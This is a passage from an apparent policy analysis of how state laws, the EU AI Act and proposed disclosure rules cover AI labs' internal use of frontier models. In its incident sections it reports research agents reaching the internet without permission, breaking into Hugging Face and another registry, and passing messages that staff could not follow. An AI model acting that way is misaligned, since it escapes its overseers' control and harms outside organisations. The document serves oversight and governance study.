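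The duty is therefore about as strict as the developer's own wording. If a lab promises a full review two weeks before any employee uses a new model, that promise is enforceable. A cautious lawyer will prefer to promise a review "where appropriate", which commits the lab to very little.

The law doesn't define "extensively" either. Suppose a lab lets 3,000 engineers use a new model to complete lines of code, and lets five researchers run the same model as an agent that can edit training code and launch training runs. Only the engineers' use is extensive if the measure is the number of users, but the researchers could easily use more computing power, since five people can run thousands of agents. The researchers' use is also more dangerous. A lab could defend any of these measures, or argue that the first two months were only a pilot.

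The word limits only the review before use. The provision on managing catastrophic risk from internal use has no such limit, so the framework must also cover the five researchers' use, but it doesn't have to do so before they start.

SB 53 also leaves developers to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and a large developer's framework must describe how it makes that judgement. Each lab thus writes its own materiality test, though outsiders can read and compare the tests.

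The larger problem is that the test applies only to deployment, which SB 53 defines as making a model available to a third party for any purpose other than mainly developing or evaluating it. Anthropic's sharing of Claude Mythos Preview with outside testers would not have counted as deployment, but its later release to partners for defensive work would have. A change to a purely internal model, however large, requires no report of its own, so the state would learn of it in the next periodic summary, if at all.

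### Summaries that only the state sees

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The schedule doesn't need Cal OES's approval. SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary should contain or how often the developer must assess the risk, so a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise.

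The reporting schedule can determine whether a summary is due before or after a model's public announcement. If Anthropic had reported by calendar quarter, its first summary would have been due on 31 March 2026, five weeks after its staff got wide access to Mythos Preview and one week before the public announcement. On a six-month schedule, it would have been due on 30 June, twelve weeks after the announcement.

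An earlier version of the bill would have told the public more. Amendments of 5 September 2025 removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with the confidential summaries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee's analysis lists this among several changes to address opponents' concerns, which also did the following:

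- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million

The committee considered the amended bill on 11 September and noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed it.

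The legislature justifies the secrecy by saying that publishing these reports could put the public at risk or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to keep the weaknesses of a lab's monitoring secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the fact that the lab is using a powerful unreleased model.

The secrecy also affects other parts of government. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly lets it pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The state's annual public report will cover only incidents. If a summary revealed a problem that other labs probably share, the law gives Cal OES no clear way to warn them.

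### Were the 2026 agent incidents reportable?

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Cal OES's reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use.

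SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. None clearly covers what happened at OpenAI, where research agents reached the internet without permission in May 2026 and broke into Hugging Face in July.

| Incident on SB 53's list | Does OpenAI's case fit? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury | No. OpenAI reported no death or injury |
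| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Probably not. The agents carried out a cyberattack, but there is no sign of damage near $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but reported no death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

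On the more natural reading, a risk of $1 billion in damage "materialises" only when damage on that scale occurs. However, one could argue that a catastrophic risk materialises as soon as an agent carries out a cyberattack without human oversight, and that any resulting harm then counts.

The deception category is harder to rule out. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so that exclusion probably wouldn't apply. The agents left each other messages, and the staff who dealt with the July outage didn't understand how the agents were communicating. Still, agents whose messages go unnoticed haven't necessarily deceived anyone. Even if they had, someone would need to show that the deception "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably dispute both points, and a state official said in August that the hack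 fell short of the threshold.

The incidents at Anthropic and Meta are easier cases because, on the public facts, neither company had to report them. Both companies blamed test set-ups that left models connected to the internet, and neither reported deception or physical injury.

This produces an odd result. A model that hides its reasoning from a monitor might trigger a report without harming anyone, while a model that breaks into another company's database does not. The incident list is a poor match for the risk it is meant to track, since unsupervised cyberattacks are one of the three kinds of behaviour in SB 53's own definition of catastrophic risk. (The law's whistleblower chapter has a broader list, which includes weight theft that damages only property. But that chapter uses the list only to identify which employees it protects.)

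If the OpenAI case had qualified for reporting, a deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI publicly disclosed it. If the count had started in late May, when one team first noticed the agents' activity, the report would have been due by mid-June, almost a month before the break-in.

### How New York and Illinois differ

Some commentary on New York's law describes a version that never took effect. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's. The original would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, around 19 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education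 (RAISE) Act* and the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, and many of the duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate start date for the internal-use summaries, so they seem to be due from 2027, a year before the state requires the framework that would produce the assessments. A lab that already makes assessments for California would have those to summarize.

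| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; the attorney general also receives incident reports |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the agency agrees to |
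| May the agency share the summaries? | The law doesn't mention it | Yes, with other government bodies | The law doesn't mention it |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
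| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois as considerably shorter than California's. When the deadlines start may matter more than how long they are. They run once the developer has learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay them by putting off a decision, as it can under the SEC's Item 1.05. But neither law specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, which was the main uncertainty in OpenAI's case.

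New York's most important addition may be the power to make rules. Its office can adopt regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Without a new law, it could probably define "extensively", prescribe what a summary must contain, or ask for reports of unauthorised access that injures nobody. The California and Illinois laws give their agencies no comparable general power.

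Registration lets a state know which companies it is regulating, something Kwon and Casper found regulators often can't establish. The required statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. It doesn't have to list the company's models, though both states can ask for more information. New York's act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It might not cover an unreleased model that a lab trains and uses in San Francisco, unless an employee uses the model from New York.

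Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, an outside auditor must check annually whether a large developer has complied with the provisions on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

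Those protections are weaker than the ones in the Gujarat experiment, because the developer chooses and pays its own auditor and no second team has to repeat any of the work. The audit also tests compliance with the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework might still get a good result. The state then receives a redacted copy of the report.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. If a lab skipped all four quarterly summaries in a year and each counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $4 million in California and $10 million each in New York and Illinois. In all three states, the penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers, even though smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

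### The first year in California

Cal OES has set up an online portal where developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the public can report incidents. The page that introduces the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the statutory sentence on summaries but doesn't explain "extensively", describe a good summary or give the number of filings. A large developer on the default schedule would have owed three summaries by the end of September 2026, but outsiders can't tell from the page whether any developer has sent one.

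From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one on whistleblower reports. These will provide the first official figures, in anonymised and aggregated form. If the year's best-known incidents didn't qualify, the first Cal OES report may contain very little.

The attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI shows that the state can investigate without an incident report, but a subpoena is not a penalty. The Hugging Face break-in probably wasn't reportable, so a case under SB 53 would more likely concern OpenAI's own commitments. The state would have to show that the company broke its published framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The exact wording of the framework, which OpenAI wrote, is therefore very important.

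Two policy reports in late 2026 assessed the laws. The more detailed is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which thirteen authors wrote for the Carnegie Endowment. They regard SB 53 as a critical first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The authors are well placed to judge, but not all of them are outsiders, because one later joined Cal OES and another joined Anthropic.

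*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares all three states. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The two reports agree more than their publishers' politics might suggest.

### Too little, or a sensible start?

Critics mainly complain that the state can't check what it receives. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments, but argues that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, seems to have had doubts too, as the group quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

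This criticism is especially strong for internal use, because outsiders can't compare a confidential summary with how the lab uses its models. The fine is also a weak deterrent, because $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, which had once fought the law, later wanted California to toughen it.

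Supporters of starting with light rules reply that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write detailed ones. Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his objection that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors call this difficulty an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. On this view, SB 53's main purpose is to produce the evidence for later laws.

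Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a narrow law also leaves more room for experiment, and expects the required disclosures to give the state the data it needs as risks emerge. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of frontier models would impose unnecessary rules on relatively benign ones. SB 53's requirements are also modest, since the major labs were already publishing safety frameworks before it passed.

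These are good arguments for starting with disclosure instead of, say, licences, but they don't justify a high threshold for what developers must disclose. A law meant to gather evidence should require reports of failures that happened to hurt nobody, because those failures are far more common than disasters and regulators can learn some of the same lessons from them. Reporting one confidentially is a small burden for a lab compared with changing how it builds its models.

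## Internal use under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

California, New York and Illinois each have laws that explicitly cover internal use. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates what companies put on the European market, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that its developer uses only internally. If it does, the European Commission could fine developers of internal general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

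The Act's strictest duties for model developers cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. Its guidance names autonomy and tool use as factors that can decide whether a model qualifies.

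Under Article 55, the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Training compute doesn't depend on release, so an internal prototype can cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it is disputed whether these duties then apply.

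### Why an unreleased model may fall outside the Act

The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which means supplying them there in the course of business. A lab that only uses a model internally does not supply it to anyone. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts any "research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

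Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supply for a company's "own use" in the EU, which could bring internal use under the Act, but the definition covers only AI systems, not models. Kwon and Casper see a tension between this definition and the research exemption, since the Act plainly contemplates some internal use. The provision on the Act's scope mentions, in a single sentence, both placing on the market and putting into service for systems, but only placing on the market for models. A court could well conclude that lawmakers left out internal use of models on purpose.

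### Why it may be covered

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act's scope because it stays in-house. The best textual support for this warning is recital 97 in the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service.

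Suppose engineers in a lab's Dublin office use an unreleased model through a coding agent that has tools, permissions and access to the company's code. The agent is an AI system that the lab has supplied for its own use in the EU. On this reading, the unreleased model inside it legally counts as placed on the market.

Under the same recital, however, the duties should not apply to a developer's own model used for "purely internal processes", provided that those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A system that mines users' personal data to make a product more engaging would probably fail the second condition. An agent that writes a third of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might fail the first, depending on whether "essential" means that the company couldn't offer the chatbot without the agent or only that doing so would take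 longer.

Right after this exception, the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that the exception never covers frontier models, or, more narrowly, that it doesn't cover such a model once the Act applies to it for some other reason. The narrow reading is hard to dismiss because EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles but don't let them override clear ones.

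Article 55 gives the broad reading some help. It requires developers to manage risks from a model's development as well as its release and use, which would be an odd duty if it began only when development was over. (A lab could answer that development continues after release, so the word still has work to do.)

The Commission leans towards treating internal use as covered by the Act. It published guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service for others, or in a way that affects people's rights in the EU. They also count a model's lifecycle from its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and treat anything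 the company later develops from that run as the same model.

That last point may matter more in practice than the argument about "own use". If a lab sells a model in Europe and its researchers use a version without refusal training, the guidelines treat both as one model, so the research version is covered even if it is only used internally. A prototype from a new pre-training run is a different model and is treated as exempt where the rules are unclear. OpenAI's research prototype in the Hugging Face case was comparable in scale to a model already on sale, but we can't tell from that whether the two came from the same run.

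The case for coverage seems fairly strong for internal versions of a released model, and reasonable for an unreleased model that a lab uses for its daily work inside the EU. It is weaker for a prototype that researchers only test. It is weakest for a model that staff use only in California and that contributes nothing essential to a European product, because "own use" has to take place in the EU.

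### What the Code asks of internal use

The Act's duties are short and general, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice that describes one detailed way to meet them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the part on safety and security. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land reported.

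The Act still binds Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that hasn't signed the Code can show compliance in other ways, but it has to persuade the AI Office that those ways are adequate. The Commission has warned that it may ask such companies for information more often. Signatories may also have to show more, since the Code states that adhering to it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

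How much the AI Office learns about a model depends far more on whether the company has released the model than on whether it has signed the Code of Practice.

| Duty under the Code | Released model that the lab also uses internally | Model the lab has never released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter evaluations during development (Measure 1.2) | Yes | Yes, if the Act reaches the model at all |
| Safety framework sent to the AI Office (1.4) | Yes | Yes, but it describes general processes |
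| Report on the model, including its use in building other models (7.1) | Yes | No |
| Update when the safety justification is "materially undermined" (7.6) | Yes | No, because there is no report to update |
| Serious incident reports (9.3) | Yes | Probably, though labs could contest it |

**Measure 1.2** requires companies to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release. These can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Each company chooses what triggers them and must justify its choice in its safety framework. The Code suggests basing triggers on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power in operation, or "affordances", meaning what the model can reach and do. For example, a company could decide to test a model again when 500 employees get access, or when the model first gets permission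 to edit training code. If the results are worrying, the company must investigate further, up to a complete new risk assessment.

The AI Office doesn't automatically see those results, but it does receive the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. If the company has defined risk tiers, the framework must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. This is unusually useful for internal models because the estimate covers when the company will have the model, not when it will release it. The AI Office could therefore learn roughly when to expect a more dangerous model before the company has finished training it. However, the estimate can be a wide range of dates, and it will be poor if the company is surprised by its own model, as Anthropic partly was by Mythos Preview.

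Measure 7.1 comes closest to requiring information about privileged tasks. For each model it places on the market, a company must give the AI Office a Model Report describing how the model has been used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what the report should include about internal deployments. A company might meet the requirement with one sentence stating that its staff use the model for coding and evaluation.

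The report also comes late for this purpose. If a lab's staff get a model six weeks before European customers do, the AI Office reads about those six weeks after they are over. If the model never goes on sale, Kwon and Casper note, the AI Office mostly has to rely on the framework, which is only a "high-level description" of the company's processes. An unreleased model might still be mentioned in another model's report, for instance because it generated that model's training data.

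### Small changes that add up

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update a Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. Most of these happen routinely with internal systems.

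Kwon and Casper's objection about small changes arises because the company decides what is material. They add that the company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could define its internal environment as low-risk and avoid the stricter safeguards.

The wording of the measure partly answers the first objection, because it compares the model with the *justification* rather than with last week's version. Suppose a lab argued that a model was safe partly because it could complete only 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The Code requires companies to list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail, so the lab wrote in its report that the argument would no longer hold above 50 percent. Weekly fine-tuning then adds half a percentage point at a time. No single week's change looks material, but in week 21 the model reaches 50.5 percent and the justification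 no longer holds. The lab can't defend itself by saying that the latest step was small. SEC staff settled on a similar comparison, alongside a yearly one, for accounting errors that build up over the years.

This works only if somebody runs the test. A lab that evaluates the model every eight weeks will find out in week 24, when the score is 52 percent. A lab whose only trigger point is a doubling of training compute may not find out at all, because light fine-tuning uses little compute. Both labs could be following frameworks they wrote themselves. The AI Office can object to the trigger points when it reads the framework, which is probably the best time for it to intervene.

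As a backstop, a company must send an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer when compared with a suitable reference model. It must also reassess its whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has been materially undermined. A near miss at another company can be such a reason if it involved a similar model.

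CSET stresses that companies can set their own risk criteria but must do so in advance and in measurable terms, which stops them from raising their risk tolerance just before a deployment decision. They can still amend the framework, but they must explain each change in a log and send the new version to the AI Office.

The objection about accumulating changes is therefore weaker than it first appears for released models, but if anything it understates the problem for unreleased ones. The six-month update applies only to models on the market, and the 12-month review starts from a model's market release. The question of whether changes have materially undermined a lab's justification also doesn't arise if the lab never had to submit one.

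### Which incidents count as serious

Measure 9.3 gives signatories a deadline for a first report that depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

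The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion about the cause is enough to start it. Kwon and Casper read the duty as covering models that a company never releases. The second item fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than anything in California's SB 53. If OpenAI became aware of its model's involvement on 20 July, the report would have been due on 25 July.

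The Act is less clear than the Code. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but doesn't list cyberattacks as such. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, therefore has more room to argue that a break-in didn't qualify. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is one of the 60 experts on the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office.

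OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it did not report two other cases, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. The other became public in September, when independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw. The AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the office had received no formal incident report.

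Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious" narrowly, which seems a fair guess from three cases. OpenAI may also be legally right, if the agents really did nothing harmful at RubyGems, but outsiders can't check that without the facts a report would contain. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced an internal framework to speed up its incident reporting and disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions.

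### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Rules on how it evaluates models and runs proceedings that can end in fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission first used its powers later that month, when it sent information requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered protection against model theft by humans or AI, outside evaluators' access, and the monitoring of released models. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the recipients. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

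This power matters for internal use because the Commission can ask without waiting for the company to decide that something is material. But the Commission still has to know what to ask about, and it has few staff for this work. Agence Europe reported that in the spring, after the news about Mythos Preview, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

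On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, it asked whether the labs run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

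Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into both companies, possibly that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

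The labs' most obvious defence is the research exemption, since both incidents happened during testing. There are at least three possible replies to it.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The argument that an agent's attack on a live company counts as such testing, because it happens outside the laboratory, seems weak. The Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data about a system outside a simulated environment, and neither lab meant to do that.

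A better argument is that the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an internal-only model had "the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that other models were involved too. One of Anthropic's three incidents involved an unreleased research model. If any of the other models were already on sale in Europe, the exemption wouldn't cover tests of them.

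The third reply, which Bloomberg's sources describe, is that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It relies on Article 55's reference to risks from development and would give the Commission the broadest reach. On 9 October, the day the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

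Timing could also limit any penalty. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the article on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. A lab could argue that the Commission can't fine it for what happened in July. That argument wouldn't cover a lab that, after 2 August, was still running tests under an inadequate risk assessment or knew about a reportable incident and didn't report it.

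## Proposals for reporting material changes in internal use

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must tell the AI Office when a change undermines its safety justification for a model, but only if the model is on the market. Several groups have proposed reports that could also cover models a lab uses only internally. The groups disagree mainly about which changes to report: those that affect the business, those that shift research from people to AI, or those that weaken the argument that a system is safe.

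### An AI item on Form 8-K

The oldest of these proposals would add AI incidents to the events that public companies report to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly et al., 2025), a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, models this requirement on Item 1.05, the SEC's rule for cyber incidents. It defines an AI incident as a development that arises from the use of AI and has a meaningful effect on the business. A bank would report a model that mispriced its loans. A software company would report losing access to another company's model if its product depended on it. A change to a model would count only if it affected operations, customers, compliance or financial results.

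To show what investors currently learn, the researchers collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified 4,952 of them as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral, so about two-thirds of the classified filings were positive. Most of the filings were about commercial matters such as licences, cloud contracts and partnerships. The largest technology companies made very few of them, with 14 from Amazon, 12 from Meta and 10 from Microsoft.

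These numbers show that readers of today's filings learn a lot about AI contracts and little about AI failures. That doesn't prove companies hid bad news. Form 8-K requires companies to report important contracts but has no item for AI failures, so most of the filings would be about deals even if every company were candid.

Strauss and colleagues prefer a business trigger to a capability threshold because courts, investors and boards already understand it. For internal use, though, the business effects may be delayed or positive. A lab that hands a quarter of its research to AI agents will probably get more done at lower cost, and nothing will have failed. If one of those agents quietly corrupts the next model's training data, the business suffers only when somebody finds out. They also suggest that SEC guidance list "impactful changes to safety guardrails" as possible incidents, which might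 cover a lab that switched off the monitoring of its agents, though the lab's lawyers would still have to consider whether an investor would care.

### Anthropic's public offering

A simpler problem with the proposal is that private companies don't file Form 8-K. Strauss and colleagues blame the JOBS Act of 2012, which raised the number of shareholders at which a company must register with the SEC from 500 to either 2,000 in total or 500 who aren't accredited (wealthy enough to invest without the usual protections). Employees who receive shares as pay don't count, and a fund that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. A lab with 3,000 employee shareholders and 1,500 wealthy investors in 15 such funds would count as having 15 shareholders. The researchers propose counting the investors inside each fund and requiring companies to register after raising, say, $1 billion privately.

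Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, according to Fortune. The offering is a good test of what securities disclosure can reveal about internal use, because registration statements carry the strictest duties in this area of law. The company must describe its business, its main risks and known trends that could materially affect its results. Growing automation of its research could well be such a trend, since it affects how many researchers the company needs and how much computing power it buys.

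Once the shares trade, an AI item on Form 8-K would add reports of sudden events. A listed company might decide that investors would care about something like the break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records in July 2026, because they could lead to lawsuits or lost customers. But the item would miss gradual changes that probably help the business, even if a safety regulator would want to know about them. For example, AI led under 1 percent of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, according to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Strauss and colleagues also want an annual section on how a company uses and oversees AI, which might include such a change up to a year later.

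They also expect disclosure to discipline companies, because markets offer cheaper capital to firms that manage risk well. That mechanism looks weak at Anthropic. Fortune reports that a trust elects most of the board, and that one share held through the co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Investors who dislike what they read about internal use can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the trust or the co-founders' company.

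### Quarterly filings on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, would keep the SEC's timetable but send the reports to a safety regulator. ARI's August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would require confidential quarterly filings on how far a lab has automated its AI research. It covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could be exempt from most of SB 53 but would probably meet this test. The blueprint also defines "deployment" to include internal use, so a lab couldn't avoid its duties by keeping a model in-house.

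ARI gives three reasons for singling out research automation. Automating research could speed up progress in every other dangerous area, such as hacking or biological weapons, until safety standards can't keep up. Human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so a disclosure system is easier to set up early. People also disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress or stall, and the labs hold the evidence that could settle this.

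The filings would rely on two auditable measures. One is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four broad categories of research activity. The other is the share of autonomous outputs that a human examines. Labs could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also have to report on whether human oversight was meaningful, judged by these conditions:

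- People can and do intervene before an AI system's output enters the wider research process.
- The volume and speed of the output leave a supervisor able to check each distinct action.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
- The review rules keep humans in control of autonomous decisions.

The second condition is important because a review rate can stay the same while the number of unreviewed changes grows. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes to a lab's code in one quarter and 40,000 in the next, and people review 20 percent both times. The number of unreviewed changes rises from 8,000 to 32,000. Similarly, the autonomous share of computing power can fall while agents do as much work as before. If autonomous work uses 30 of the 100 units in a category, and the lab adds 50 units of experiments that people designed, the autonomous share falls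 from 30 to 20 percent. Reporting totals alongside the percentages would fix both problems.

Between quarterly filings, a lab would have to report a material change in research automation within four business days of discovering it. This is better than counting from the day the company decides an event is material, as Item 1.05 does, but perhaps not by much, because a lab could argue that it hasn't discovered a material change until it has judged the change material.

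ARI doesn't define "material". Congress would set the categories, and the regulator would later work out the subcategories, measurement rules and filing deadlines. This is sensible for a field that changes faster than legislation, but it leaves the most important choice, what counts as material, to the regulator. If the regulator set the threshold at a rise of ten percentage points since the last quarterly filing, a lab whose autonomous share rose by three points a month would never have to file a material-change report, because the share would rise by only nine points between filings. The quarterly filings would still show the rise, which is a good argument for requiring both types of report.

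The trigger also seems to cover increases in automation but not reductions in oversight. Under the blueprint, a material-change filing contains gains in automation and any safeguards those gains activated. A lab that kept automation constant but cut human review from 40 percent of outputs to 5 percent would have no clear duty to report the cut before the end of the quarter.

The penalties fit the evidence on how companies use discretion. A lab could be penalized for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone, and it could correct honest mistakes without penalty. Government examiners would check labs from the start. If a market for outside verifiers develops, each lab would eventually have two for each area of risk, one that it chooses and one that the government assigns. Their fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. This resembles the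 system that reduced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

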